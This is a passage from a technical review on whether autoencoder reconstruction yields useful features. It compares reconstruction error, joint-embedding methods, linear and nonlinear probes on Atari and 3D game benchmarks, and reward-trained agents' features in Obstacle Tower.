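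Balestriero and LeCun's measurements also suggest that masks need to suit the images. Masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100 photographs, particularly for small codes. On a set of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, every form of masking except hiding single pixels lowered it. The best patch size varied between datasets and is hard to choose without labels. But the potential gain is large. Balestriero and LeCun cite an increase in the masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% without masks during training to 74% with them.

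### Error and accuracy in practice

*A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (Alberti, Seuret et al., 2017), which predates this theory, criticized the common practice of judging an autoencoder's features by how well it reconstructs its input. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct may ignore details that matter for the labels. A perfect reconstruction may mean only that the network passed the input straight through, and a bad decoder can produce a poor reconstruction from a good code.

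They trained ten autoencoder configurations on six datasets (digits, photographs and pages of historical manuscripts) and concluded that reconstruction error did not correlate with classification accuracy. Their figures do show some pattern, at least before they adjusted the encoders with labels. With Euclidean distance as the error, lower error went with higher accuracy on all six datasets when the classifier was a small neural network, and the correlation was statistically significant on four. With a linear classifier, lower error went with lower accuracy on five datasets, but only one of those correlations was significant.

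One possible explanation is that more accurate reconstructions require more information in the code, which a neural network can use but a linear classifier often can't. Ten configurations are too few to establish this. If this is right, reconstruction error is a better guide to what information the code contains than to whether a linear classifier can use it.

Making an encoder's features more useful can make reconstructions worse. Alberti and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on one manuscript, using labels for what each pixel of the page belonged to, then retrained its decoder. Classification improved, but reconstruction error rose. The new reconstructions no longer showed the stains on the parchment, which vary from page to page but don't help distinguish text from background.

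Reconstruction error is also an unreliable guide to how wide to make the code. Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma (2020), in *What is a meaningful representation of protein sequences?*, trained autoencoders on protein sequences with codes of up to 10,000 numbers. Reconstruction of sequences held back from training kept improving up to the largest size, but accuracy on three prediction tasks began to fall somewhere between 500 and 1,000 numbers, probably in part because the labelled data were limited. Proteins are not images, but a researcher who used reconstruction error to choose the width of an image baseline could also make the code too wide and weaken the baseline.

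### Rate, distortion and usefulness

Tschannen and colleagues explain the gap with two quantities from the theory of data compression. The rate R is the average information cost of the code, which is the Kullback–Leibler term in the loss of a variational autoencoder. The distortion D is the reconstruction term, measured in nats. If H is the entropy of the images, the average information needed to specify one, then

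R ≥ H − D.

The loss of an ordinary variational autoencoder is D + R, so it can't fall below H. Many combinations of D and R give the same loss. If H is 100 nats, an autoencoder with R = 60 and D = 40 has a loss of 100, and so does one with R = 0 and D = 100, whose code is empty. The second case requires a decoder that can model the images fully without the code. A decoder that treats pixels as independent given the code, as squared error assumes, usually can't do this, so an empty code is mainly a risk with more powerful decoders.

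Fixing the rate in advance would rule out an empty code, but Tschannen and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because rate and distortion describe how much a code stores, not what it stores or in what form. They propose usefulness as a third dimension and illustrate it with two imagined autoencoders. One has a high rate and low distortion because its code stores where the objects are and its decoder supplies their appearance. The other produces blurry copies, but its code contains more information about which kinds of objects are present. The second is better for classifying objects, and the first for locating them.

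In a game, the best autoencoder for predicting the ball's position may not be the best for predicting which enemy is on the screen. Usefulness also depends on the probe used on the code, so the ranking of autoencoders can change when a nonlinear probe replaces a linear one. If the label is known beforehand, a researcher can define distortion as the error in predicting it, which makes a low-distortion code useful by definition, but this is supervised learning, which the baseline has to avoid.

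### Lower loss, chance accuracy

In the lamp example, the bottleneck drops the useful input because its variance is small. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) constructs data in which the useful factor does not show up in the variances at all.

Each sample contains noise and two hidden factors, a and b. Factor a adds variance along a direction u, so principal component analysis can find that direction. Factor b shifts the sample along another direction, v, but the model rescales the data so that the variance along v matches that of pure noise. In the main example, a follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and b equals √2 when a is more than about 0.67 from zero and −√2 otherwise. So a determines b, but their correlation is zero because a and −a give the same b. The label is the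 side of zero on which the sample falls along v.

Conde Mendes and colleagues studied autoencoders with a single unit that use the same weights for encoding and decoding. The linear autoencoder aligned with the direction u and classified at chance. Autoencoders with certain nonlinear functions, including ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), learned both u and v and classified much better. The loss of a suitable nonlinear autoencoder contains a term that links the two directions. Once the weights partly align with u, this term moves them towards v. The linear loss has no such term because it depends only on variances and covariances.

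The nonlinear autoencoders nonetheless had higher reconstruction errors on both training and test data. This is unavoidable with one bottleneck unit, because every reconstruction has to lie on a single line through the origin, and the linear autoencoder outputs the point on that line closest to the original. A deep decoder is not confined to a line, so a deep autoencoder can beat the linear one on reconstruction error as well.

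This geometry does not determine how two nonlinear functions rank, so comparing them is more informative. ReLU had a higher test error than ELU, a smoother function, but classified better with enough training data. Nonlinearity alone did not guarantee useful features either, since an autoencoder with the tanh function failed to find v in this example. Conde Mendes and colleagues acknowledge that a single unit and one special kind of dependence are a narrow basis for conclusions about larger networks.

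### Comparing vectors instead of pixels

One alternative is to train without pixel error, as joint-embedding methods do. They make two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and train an encoder to give both versions similar vectors. A constraint stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector. There is no decoder, so the encoder is not rewarded for storing the sky just to reproduce it.

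*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) derives exact solutions for linear versions of joint embedding and reconstruction. In the reconstruction version, the encoder receives an altered image and the decoder must restore the original. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, and let v be an input's natural variance and c the variance that the alterations add to it. Reconstruction then favors the inputs with the highest v²/(v + c), and joint embedding favors those with the highest v/(v + c). The second ratio depends only on the size of c relative to v, so a high-variance input has no built-in advantage.

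If the alterations add a variance of 1 to the lamp, joint embedding gives the lamp a score of 1/2 and keeps it as long as they add more than 100, the sky's natural variance, to the sky. Reconstruction also gives the lamp 1/2, but it keeps the sky unless the alterations add more than 19,900 to the sky's variance. If the sky's natural variance were only 0.25, reconstruction would keep the lamp without any alteration of the sky, while joint embedding would still need the alterations to add more than 0.25. Van Assel and colleagues' general result has the same form. The requirement on the alterations is weaker for reconstruction when irrelevant variation is weak, and weaker for joint embedding when it is strong. With one relevant input, the boundary between weak and strong is that input's own variance.

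Their experiments with deep networks are consistent with this. They corrupted ImageNet photographs with pixelation, noise and blur, and compared the accuracy of linear probes at the mildest and most severe settings. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. The networks also differed in other ways (BYOL used a different architecture), so the training target may not account for the whole gap.

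These results don't show that joint embedding is the better baseline in general. Like an autoencoder, it keeps the sky unless the alterations change it, and choosing to alter the sky requires knowing that it is irrelevant. Some alterations can also remove the concept from the features. Random cropping and shifting train an encoder to ignore where things are, which makes it harder for a probe to predict the ball's column.

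*JAISP* (2026) describes a model that combines images from the Rubin and Euclid telescopes. Its developers tried several other designs, including aligning feature vectors, but these could not locate stars and galaxies precisely enough. Two patches of sky could have almost identical vectors even though their sources were at slightly different positions. The developers switched to predicting the pixels of a withheld colour band, which they argue forces the network to preserve the layout of every source. A narrow bottleneck can still drop a faint source, just as it can drop a small ball in a game image. But many of the concepts that researchers probe for in games are positions, and for these the astronomers' experience is evidence in favour of reconstruction.

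*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) compares reconstruction with the prediction of feature vectors and also reaches a mixed conclusion, calling it "premature to dismiss reconstruction". Reconstruction can use up a code on irrelevant variation, but with suitable capacity and architecture it can also make the encoding of relevant variables sharper and more stable.

### When the error is informative

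Reconstruction error can show that the code contains information about a concept if the error is lower than would be possible without that information. In the lamp example, a decoder with no information about x₂ has an error of at least 1, so if the error is below 1, the code must contain some information about the lamp. An error of 1 or more is inconclusive.

Researchers can make the same calculation for a game. If the 2 by 2 ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a black 84 by 84 screen, leaving its position out of the code adds almost 4 to the summed squared error, or about 0.00057 to the mean squared error. An autoencoder whose average error on new frames is below this must encode some information about where the ball is. If the error is 0.001, the code may or may not contain that information. Even below the threshold, a linear probe may be unable to read the information, and the error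 does not show which of two such autoencoders makes it easier to read.

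## What probes find in autoencoder codes of game frames

The lamp and the four-pixel ball are invented examples with numbers chosen for convenience. Anand and colleagues' Atari benchmark uses real games. It gives scores for a variational autoencoder and several alternatives on the same frames, with labels from the console's memory.

### The Atari memory-label benchmark

The benchmark has 308 labelled variables in 22 games. Anand and colleagues sorted them into five groups: the position of the player's character; the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles; the positions of other objects such as enemies; the displayed scores, clocks and lives; and a miscellaneous group that includes whether each brick in Breakout is present.

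The table gives the F1 scores of linear probes on six encoders, using frames from random play. All six encoders have the same basic design, which reduces a full frame of 160 by 210 pixels to 256 numbers. One is the encoder of a variational autoencoder, one kept its random initial weights, and one learned to predict the pixels of the next frame. Two others, CPC (contrastive predictive coding) and ST-DIM (spatiotemporal deep infomax), used contrastive learning, which does not use a decoder. The last was trained on the labels together with its probe, to show roughly how well this design can do.

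| Encoder | Mean of 22 games | Small objects | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Random encoder | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Next-frame prediction | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| CPC | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Full supervision | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

On average, the variational autoencoder gave slightly worse features than an untrained, random encoder. It beat the random encoder in 11 games, tied in two and lost in nine, but two of the losses were large. It scored 0.38 against 0.68 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0.01 against 0.50 in Freeway. Across the other 20 games, the two encoders' average scores were nearly equal.

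The Freeway score equals that of always guessing the most common value, as one would expect if the code were empty, with every unit at μ = 0 and s = 1. Anand and colleagues don't say whether the code was empty.

The source of the frames also matters. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed a trained agent's own features. On frames from that agent, the variational autoencoder and the random encoder both averaged 0.38, and in Pong the autoencoder scored 0.24 and the random encoder 0.10. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that this autoencoder was no better on average than an untrained encoder, but not that it was worse. The other methods kept their order on these frames, with 0.54 for next-frame prediction, 0.56 for CPC and 0.62 for ST-DIM.

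Anand and colleagues attribute the low scores for small objects to pixel error, which hardly penalises a model for getting a few pixels wrong. This is consistent with the ball in Pong covering only four pixels, but it can't fully explain the Pong score of 0.09. That score is an average over groups of variables, and it is too low for any group to have scored well. The probes must also have done badly on the paddles and the score display, which cover many more pixels than the ball.

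The scoring also gives no credit for close predictions. Each probe chooses among 256 separate values, so placing the ball one pixel too far left counts the same as placing it on the wrong side of the screen. A code that gives the ball's rough position could therefore still have a low F1.

### Predicting the next frame

Next-frame prediction scored 0.70 in Pong, although it also minimises pixel error and its decoder has the same design as the variational autoencoder's. The ball's size can't explain the difference, because the ball is just as small in the next frame. The encoder received one frame at a time, which doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so encoding the ball would, if anything, have reduced the predictor's pixel error less than the autoencoder's.

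The variational autoencoder's penalty on information, which can remove small objects from the code, is more likely to have caused the Pong result than reconstruction itself. A plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor penalty, would have helped identify the cause, but Anand and colleagues did not include one.

### Training by contrast

ST-DIM instead trains the network to pick the next frame out of a batch of candidates, given the current frame. The network does this separately for many patches, each about one sixteenth of the screen.

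Let z be the 256-number code of the current frame and pⱼ the features of one patch in candidate frame j. The network gives each candidate a score sⱼ = zᵀWpⱼ, where W is a learned matrix, and the loss for that patch is

−ln [exp(s_true) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)].

If the network can't distinguish the true frame from the other 63 candidates, it gives all 64 the same score, and the loss is ln 64, or about 4.2. If it scores the true frame 3 higher than each of the others, it gives that frame a probability of 0.24, and the loss falls to about 1.4.

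A second part of the ST-DIM loss compares each patch of the current frame with the same patch in the candidates. If the ball is all that changes in a patch, the network can lower this part of the loss only by encoding the ball. It doesn't matter that the ball has just four pixels, because the loss counts patches, whereas an autoencoder's loss counts pixels.

Anand and colleagues tested how much the patches matter by training a version that compared only whole frames. It scored 0.37 for small objects, compared with 0.51 for the full method, and its overall mean fell from 0.68 to 0.55. Another version took its wrong candidates from a different game and averaged 0.26, well below the random encoder. A network can distinguish Pong from Breakout without encoding the ball's position, so that task does little to train it to encode positions.

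Contrastive training can also fail when one feature makes the task too easy. In Boxing, a clock on the screen shows the time left in the round, and reading it is almost enough to identify the next frame. Probes on CPC's code reached an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.15 and 0.04 for the opponent's horizontal and vertical position. The variational autoencoder scored 0.03 for the clock and 0.32 and 0.22 for the opponent. ST-DIM scored 0.92 for the clock and did much better than CPC on the opponent (0.51 and 0.38), presumably because the clock doesn't help in patches that don't contain it. Next-frame prediction was about as good as ST-DIM at locating the boxers. Anand and colleagues suggest combining pixel-based and contrastive training, since the first favours large objects and the second favours whatever varies most unpredictably.

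The comparison favours ST-DIM in one way. For a given patch, ST-DIM's score is a weighted sum of the code, a form Anand and colleagues chose because it pushes the encoder towards linearly predictable features. They then tested all the encoders with linear probes. The variational autoencoder's training didn't push its code towards such features, so some of the gap between 0.40 and 0.68 may come from how accessible the concepts are to a linear probe.

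### Nonlinear probes and smaller codes

Tupper and Neshatian, in *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari* (2020), changed the probes to address both concerns. They used regression for positions, which gives partial credit for a near miss, and reported R-squared. They also gave each probe a hidden layer so it could decode some concepts that a weighted sum can't.

The experiments used plain, variational and beta-variational (β = 4) autoencoders on Asteroids, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. Each type was trained on each game with ten code sizes, from 10 to 100 units, making 120 autoencoders. Each learned from 100,000 full-size greyscale frames collected by trained agents.

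The plain autoencoders did best overall, which surprised Tupper and Neshatian because people expect the variational types to have advantages. In Pong the order was clear: plain, then variational, then beta-variational. In Boxing, both variational types did much worse than the plain one on the clock and scores. In Asteroids and Ms. Pac-Man, which have more objects, all three did poorly and no type was consistently ahead.

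The order of the Pong results matches what we would expect from a penalty on encoding the ball's position. Tupper and Neshatian added the summed squared error to the divergence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, drawing a white 2 by 2 ball on black then reduces the loss by 4 nats. On a full-size frame, the ball has 209 × 159 possible positions, which take 10.4 nats to tell apart, and a β of 4 raises the penalty to about 42 nats. A plain autoencoder has no such penalty. The actual ball and background differ from this example, so the calculation only shows that the penalty is large enough to matter.

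How accurately the autoencoders redrew frames did not reliably predict their probe scores. In Boxing, all three types redrew both fighters in the right place, but the probes' R-squared for the fighters' positions never rose much above 0.6. If a fighter is equally likely to be in any of 100 columns, an R-squared of 0.6 corresponds to a typical error of about 18 columns, which would be obvious in a redrawn frame.

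In Pong, the plain autoencoder still reconstructed the ball clearly with a 10-unit code, although the probe scores for the ball's position had fallen sharply as the code shrank. The scores for the points display held up until the code shrank from 20 units to 10, then dropped sharply, although the reconstructed frames did not visibly change.

Poor reconstructions were also an unreliable guide to what probes could read from the code. The variational and beta-variational autoencoders reconstructed the Boxing clock and scores equally poorly, but the probes read these values far better from the variational autoencoder's code than from the other's. In Asteroids, a plain autoencoder with 100 units reconstructed the player's ship and the small asteroids, which the other two types did not, yet its probe scores were no better than theirs.

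Tupper and Neshatian suggest that the codes for the fighters were too compressed for even a nonlinear probe to decode. That's plausible, but their probes were small, and they shrank with the code because the hidden layer had as many units as the code. A probe that predicts a position has 10,201 parameters on a 100-unit code and 121 on a 10-unit code. Some of the decline at small code sizes may therefore come from weaker probes. A fixed probe size would have separated the effect of compression from the effect of probe size.

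### Missing or inaccessible

In the Pong experiments of Tucker and colleagues, by contrast, the ball could be almost absent from the decoded frame. A probe for the ball's position would do badly on both kinds of autoencoder. When the decoder draws the ball in the right place, the code contains its position but the probe can't read it, whereas a code that produces a frame without the ball may have lost the position, in which case no probe could recover it.

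A stronger probe or more labels may recover a concept that is in the code but hard to extract. If the concept is missing from the code, the autoencoder itself has to change, and Tucker and colleagues designed their pixel-class autoencoder to address this problem.

If πₖ is the probability that the decoder gives a pixel of belonging to class k, and μₖ and σₖ are the learned brightness and spread of that class, the loss for a pixel of brightness x is

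−ln Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²),

where N is the density of a normal distribution. In Pong, one class might be the background and another the ball and paddles. Training adjusts the brightnesses and spreads together with the network's weights.

This loss also rewards partial knowledge much more than squared error does. If the code narrows the ball's position to ten separate places, the best copy under squared error is a blurred one with ten faint balls, and its expected error is 3.6 instead of 4, an improvement of 10%. The simplified decoder with two classes, black and white, had a loss of about 34 nats per frame without any information about the ball. With the ten places known, it can give 40 pixels a 1 in 10 chance of being white, which reduces its loss to 13 nats, an improvement of more than 60%. An encoder that only roughly locates the ball therefore already gets most of the benefit, so training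 has a clear path towards encoding the ball's position.

The evidence for this remedy is thin. Tucker and colleagues compared a few decoded Pong frames by eye and did not probe the codes, so their autoencoder may have restored the missing ball without making its position easy to read from the codes. They also used the codes as input to a network that learns a reward by distinguishing an expert's play from a learner's. In Catcher, a simple game of falling blocks, players trained with the codes did no better than players trained with raw images. In Enduro, a racing game, the codes made the network much less prone to memorising the expert's examples. A network given the codes of 1,024 frames memorised less than one given about 16 times as many raw frames.

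*What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, in which Zhang probed IRIS, also reports probes of DIAMOND, a system that generates the next frame of a game by gradually removing noise from an image. At one layer of DIAMOND's decoder, the ball's horizontal position in Breakout is a clear example of an inaccessible concept. A linear probe for it had an R-squared of −0.27, worse than always predicting the average, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 0.91 on the same activations.

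The ball's vertical position in IRIS looks more like a missing concept. The best linear probe reached only 0.58 and the best nonlinear probe 0.59. Such a small gain is expected if the information isn't there, although a different kind of probe, or one trained on more labels, might still find it.

The same distinction applies when researchers use reconstructed images as evidence. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that represents each Boxing fighter as a vector. The paper checks whether the vectors keep the fighters' positions by training a new four-layer decoder to redraw the screen from the two vectors, and the decoder succeeded on frames it had not seen. This is good evidence that the vectors contain the positions. But the decoder is a nonlinear network trained on 10,000 frames, and Tupper and Neshatian's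 results for the same game show that probe scores can be mediocre even when the reconstructions are accurate.

Anand and colleagues used only linear probes on Pong and did not publish the autoencoder's reconstructions, so their result can't show whether the code lacked the ball's position or held it in a form those probes couldn't read. A reconstruction with the ball in the right place would have suggested that the code held the position.

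### Three-dimensional games and imitation

Atari screens are flat and simple. In *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images*, Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues (2022) ran linear probes on footage from three-dimensional environments: the shooting game Doom, the driving simulator CARLA and Google's research football game. They trained encoders on 50,000 frames from each environment, using three methods that compare altered versions of an image. The baseline was an encoder trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

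| Environment | ImageNet baseline | SimCLR | BYOL | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| CARLA | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Football | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The scores are average R-squared values. Training on the game's own frames helped in eight of the nine cases. Football scores are low for all methods, partly because the labels include the positions of 22 players, many of whom are off screen and can't be located from the image. Trivedi and colleagues' results show that a photograph classifier is a weak baseline for game footage, but they did not test an autoencoder, so the results don't show how reconstruction would have compared.

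A better test of usefulness might be whether the features help an agent act. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2021), Chen, Toyer and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's actions from images. They first pretrained most of each agent's network with one of five methods, including a variational autoencoder. They compared the results with those of an agent without pretraining that trained on randomly altered images, such as rotated or shifted ones.

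The learned features added little. Preparation with the variational autoencoder gave a statistically significant gain in three of 14 conditions from ten tasks, without a correction for the number of tests. In two of those three, an agent with neither preparation nor altered images did at least as well. When the task was to move a simulated arm to a target, altering the images raised the score from 452 to 874, and adding the autoencoder raised it to 880. The autoencoder lowered the score from 690 to 458 when the task was to make a simulated cheetah run.

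Chen and colleagues suggest that actions often depend on small local details. A difference of a few degrees in heading might make an expert turn left instead of right, but it hardly changes the image. When they plotted the autoencoder's codes for CoinRun, a platform game, frames with a similar expected reward clustered together, but frames with the same expert action did not. Being close to the coin at the end of a level changes much of the screen, so it is easier to detect in a code that favours large visual differences.

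These experiments did not measure what a frozen code contains, because the agents' training kept adjusting the encoder, which could add details the autoencoder had dropped or erase ones it had kept. A concept that a probe can read perfectly well from the code may also give an agent no advantage if the agent could have learned it quickly anyway.

### Comparisons from 2026

The Atari scores are historical results from one kind of variational autoencoder. A more recent and better controlled comparison suggests the opposite. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical encoders on videos of Walker, a simulated two-legged body. One was part of an autoencoder. The other was trained with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the network receives a video with parts hidden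 and predicts feature vectors for those parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target vectors from the whole video.

Each encoder turned a clip of eight colour frames (169,344 numbers) into 1,176 numbers, each rounded to one of five or nine levels. Linear probes then predicted 24 properties of the body in the last frame, including its height, the orientation of its parts and their velocities. The mean R-squared was 0.78 for the autoencoder and 0.47 for JEPA.

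Reconstruction did worse than contrastive training on Atari in 2019 but better than feature prediction on Walker in 2026. Several differences could explain this. Kosova and Croce's autoencoder has no penalty on information, and its code is a grid in which each entry belongs to a patch of the image, which helps preserve detail. Walker's body is also a larger target than a ball, although it fills only a small part of the frame. The comparison methods were different too, with ST-DIM used on Atari and JEPA on Walker. JEPA became unstable when Kosova and Croce hid about 90% of the frame, as the original recipe does, so they hid about half. The compression ratio does not explain the results, since it is about 144 to 1 for Walker and 131 to 1 for the Atari frames.

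JEPA had advantages that the probe scores on clean frames do not show. When Kosova and Croce added noise to the images, its probe scores fell less than the autoencoder's. They also trained networks to predict future codes step by step, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Over 47 steps, this made the average error 6.5 times as large for JEPA and 8.0 times as large for the autoencoder as it would have been with correct inputs. They acknowledge that the study covers one environment and small models.

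Noise in the images can change how models rank on probe scores. In the simulated systems of *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, the codes of several autoencoders quickly stopped matching the true state as noise increased, while JEPA's codes continued to match it. The paper questions this result because JEPA had learned to predict and the autoencoders had not, so it adds a prediction task to the autoencoders' training to make the comparison more even.

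Probing can introduce a similar imbalance. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a test of whether features capture a signal and ignore a distracting one. The probe for the variational autoencoder reads the encoder's output for the current frame, but the probe for JEPA reads the output of an additional component that predicts the next code. A higher score for JEPA could therefore come from that component rather than from a better encoder.

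The type of probe still matters. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) uses linear and nonlinear probes to compare two versions of JEPA on a task in which an agent pushes a block. The new version matched or beat the old one on most measures, but a linear probe predicted the block's angle slightly less well from the new version. An average over concepts and probes would hide that exception.

In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared six encoders as the basis for models that predict video from a robot's camera. They concluded that image quality alone is not enough to choose between encoders, and they favour encoders trained to capture what is in an image over those trained to reproduce it. Kosova and Croce point out that these encoders also differed in size and training data, so the training target may not explain the whole difference.

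None of these 2026 studies repeats the comparison on the 22 Atari games, so the gap of 0.28 between the variational autoencoder and ST-DIM is still the benchmark's result for that pair. It is not a general measure of how far reconstruction lags behind, since reconstruction leads by 0.31 in R-squared in the one matched comparison here. Zhang's score of 0.83 for the Breakout ball's horizontal position shows that a linear probe can read a small object's position from a newer autoencoder's code. Testing a plain autoencoder on the original benchmark, with both linear and nonlinear probes, would show how much of the 2019 gap came from the information penalty and how much from the probes.

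## When the agent's own network gives better features, and when it does not

An agent's encoder learns from rewards instead of pixel errors, so unlike an autoencoder, it may keep a four-pixel ball and drop the scenery. Two experiments compared the features of trained agents with those of an autoencoder, with opposite results. The agent's features were better for all six concepts in a simulated maze, but worse in 20 of 22 Atari games.

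### What training to act preserves

Rewards affect a hidden layer only through the outputs that depend on it. Let h be the activations of the last hidden layer, and suppose the network estimates an action's value as Q = u·h + c, where u holds the output weights. If the target is T, the loss is (Q − T)², and its derivative with respect to h is

2(Q − T)u.

In the background section's example, the estimate was 0.50 and the target was 0.594, so the derivative is −0.188u. The learning algorithm passes this derivative back through the encoder and adjusts the weights. The size of the correction depends on how large the error was, not on how many pixels caused it.

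Suppose two frames of the paddle game differ only in the ball's position. In one, the paddle will reach the ball and the true value is 0.5. In the other, it will miss and the true value is −0.5. If the hidden layer has the same activations for both frames, the agent's best value estimate for both is 0, and the squared error is 0.25. Enlarging the ball from 2 by 2 pixels to 20 by 20 would raise an autoencoder's penalty for omitting it from 4 to 400 but leave the agent's penalty at 0.25.

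The sky and lamp from the earlier example show what happens to everything else. There, a one-unit autoencoder kept the sky's brightness x₁ (variance 100) and dropped the lamp's, x₂ (variance 1). Now suppose that a network has to estimate a value that equals x₂, and that its output is a single hidden unit, h₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The average squared error is

100w₁² + (w₂ − 1)²,

which is lowest at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. This network keeps only the lamp.

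A second hidden unit that the output ignores would keep its random starting weights, because no error reaches it. If h₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, a linear probe can still recover the sky exactly, as 2h₂ − 0.4h₁. Training to act therefore doesn't have to erase information the agent doesn't need, but it does nothing to preserve it. In a real network, this information may disappear, because the output weights also change and units can get stuck at zero. A probe that recovers the sky from this agent would succeed because of the starting weights, not the training, which is why researchers also probe an untrained encoder.

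Rewards are also a sparse training signal. An autoencoder gets an error for every pixel of every frame, while an agent may act for a long time before any reward arrives. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some agents received camera images, and others received codes from a variational autoencoder trained beforehand on 10,000 frames of random movement. When the object was always in the same place, agents using codes succeeded almost every time after 10,000 attempts, while those using images succeeded about 20% of the time. When the object was placed randomly, agents using codes succeeded nearly 40% of the time, and those using images never learned the task.

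McInroe and colleagues also used principal component analysis to plot the networks' hidden activations in three dimensions. In the trained agents, moments with similar rewards lay close together. The same was true of an untrained network with random weights, provided it received the autoencoder's codes instead of images. The reward in this task depends mainly on the distance between the gripper and the object, and a code from which the arm can be reconstructed probably contains that distance. So a hidden layer organised by reward isn't evidence that training on rewards organised it. They compared the plots by eye, and the two kinds of agent had different architectures, but the result fits what Chen and colleagues saw in CoinRun, where an autoencoder's codes clustered by expected reward and not by the expert's action.

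### An agent and an autoencoder in the same maze

Clay and colleagues worked in Obstacle Tower, a simulated building with randomly generated floors. Level doors, marked with a yellow arrow, lead to the next floor. Key doors open only for an agent that has picked up a key, and blue orbs extend the time limit. The lighting varies randomly between rooms. At each step the agent chooses how to walk, how to turn its body, how to turn its camera, and whether to jump, which gives 54 combinations.

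The curiosity-driven agent has the same encoder design as the autoencoder and the supervised classifier, and it learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A PPO network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the current situation's value. Training gradually raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Here too, errors reach the hidden layer only through the output weights.

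The six concepts were level doors, green doors, key doors, other doors, keys and time orbs. Clay and colleagues designed fast concept mapping to read them from the features without training. The method finds pairs of units that are active together whenever the concept is in view. A unit counts as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeds that unit's average.

A small example with six units and three labelled images of a level door shows the procedure.

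| Labelled image | Active units |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 4 |
| Second | 1, 2, 5 |
| Third | 1, 2, 4, 6 |

1. Count how many images each pair of active units occurs in. Units 1 and 2 are active together in three images, units 1 and 4 in two, and units 2 and 4 in two. Every other pair occurs once at most.
2. Keep the strongest pairs, here the top three, and divide their counts by the total of 7. The weights are 0.43 for the pair 1–2 and 0.29 each for 1–4 and 2–4.
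3. For a new image, add up the weights of the kept pairs that are active in it. If units 1, 2 and 3 are active, only the pair 1–2 is present, so the evidence is 0.43. If units 2, 3 and 5 are active, the evidence is 0.
4. Report the concept as present if the evidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.2.

Clay and colleagues used five labelled images per concept, kept ten pairs and set the threshold at 0.2. They tested each concept on 250 images that showed it and 250 that showed other concepts, so guessing would be right half the time. They repeated the test with 100 random sets of five images.

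The agent's features gave higher accuracy than the autoencoder's for all six concepts. On average they did about as well as the classifier's features, although the classifier had learned from millions of labels for these objects. For level doors, Clay and colleagues also varied the number of labelled images from 1 to 50. The agent's features beat chance with a single labelled image and were much more accurate than the autoencoder's at every number of images tested.

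The agent's network did poorly on keys and key doors. The agent could open level doors and green doors and collect orbs, which took it to level five, where keys first appear, but it had trouble using keys. Clay and colleagues conclude that the network did not yet encode keys well because the agent's behaviour did not yet depend on them. The gradient argument predicts this, but rarity and size may also explain it, since an agent that gets stuck at level five sees few keys, and a key covers fewer pixels than a door. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

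The group's earlier agent offers some support for the first explanation. According to its project page, *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, that agent reached level 8 on average. One visual unit correlated most with the agent's value estimate. Its activity spiked when the agent went through level doors or got other rewards, and many of the frames that activated it contained doors and orbs. These correlations come from one agent, with no autoencoder for comparison.

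### Does the readout favour the agent?

Fast concept mapping works best on codes in which few units are active at once. Over 8,400 frames, an average of 8 of the 256 units in the agent's code were active. The autoencoder's and classifier's codes were much denser.

The 256 units form 32,640 pairs. Under the definition of "active", a unit whose activation varies evenly around a positive average is active in roughly half of all images. Suppose this is true of every unit, and that each is active independently of the others and of what the image shows. Each pair is then active in a quarter of the images, and the probability that it is active in all five labelled images is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 32 pairs will pass that test by chance, more than three times the number needed to fill the ten places in the definition. These pairs are also each active in a quarter of the images without the concept,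 so the average evidence in those images is 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2.

With 8 of 256 units active, a given pair is active in about 1 image in 1,000. Across five images, only 0.3 pairs are expected to be active at least twice by chance, so almost any repeated pair is informative about the concept. A dense code could do badly on this test even if a linear probe could easily decode the concept from it, because many pairs would repeat by chance.

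The classifier's results are evidence against density explaining the whole result. Its code was also dense, yet fast concept mapping worked about as well on it as on the agent's code. The method can work on a dense code if enough units respond strongly to the concept. But the classifier was trained on these concepts, so its units had every opportunity to respond that way, and its own output layer still predicted the concepts more accurately than fast concept mapping did from the same features. Fast concept mapping therefore misses some of the information in the features, and it may miss more in the autoencoder's code than in the agent's.

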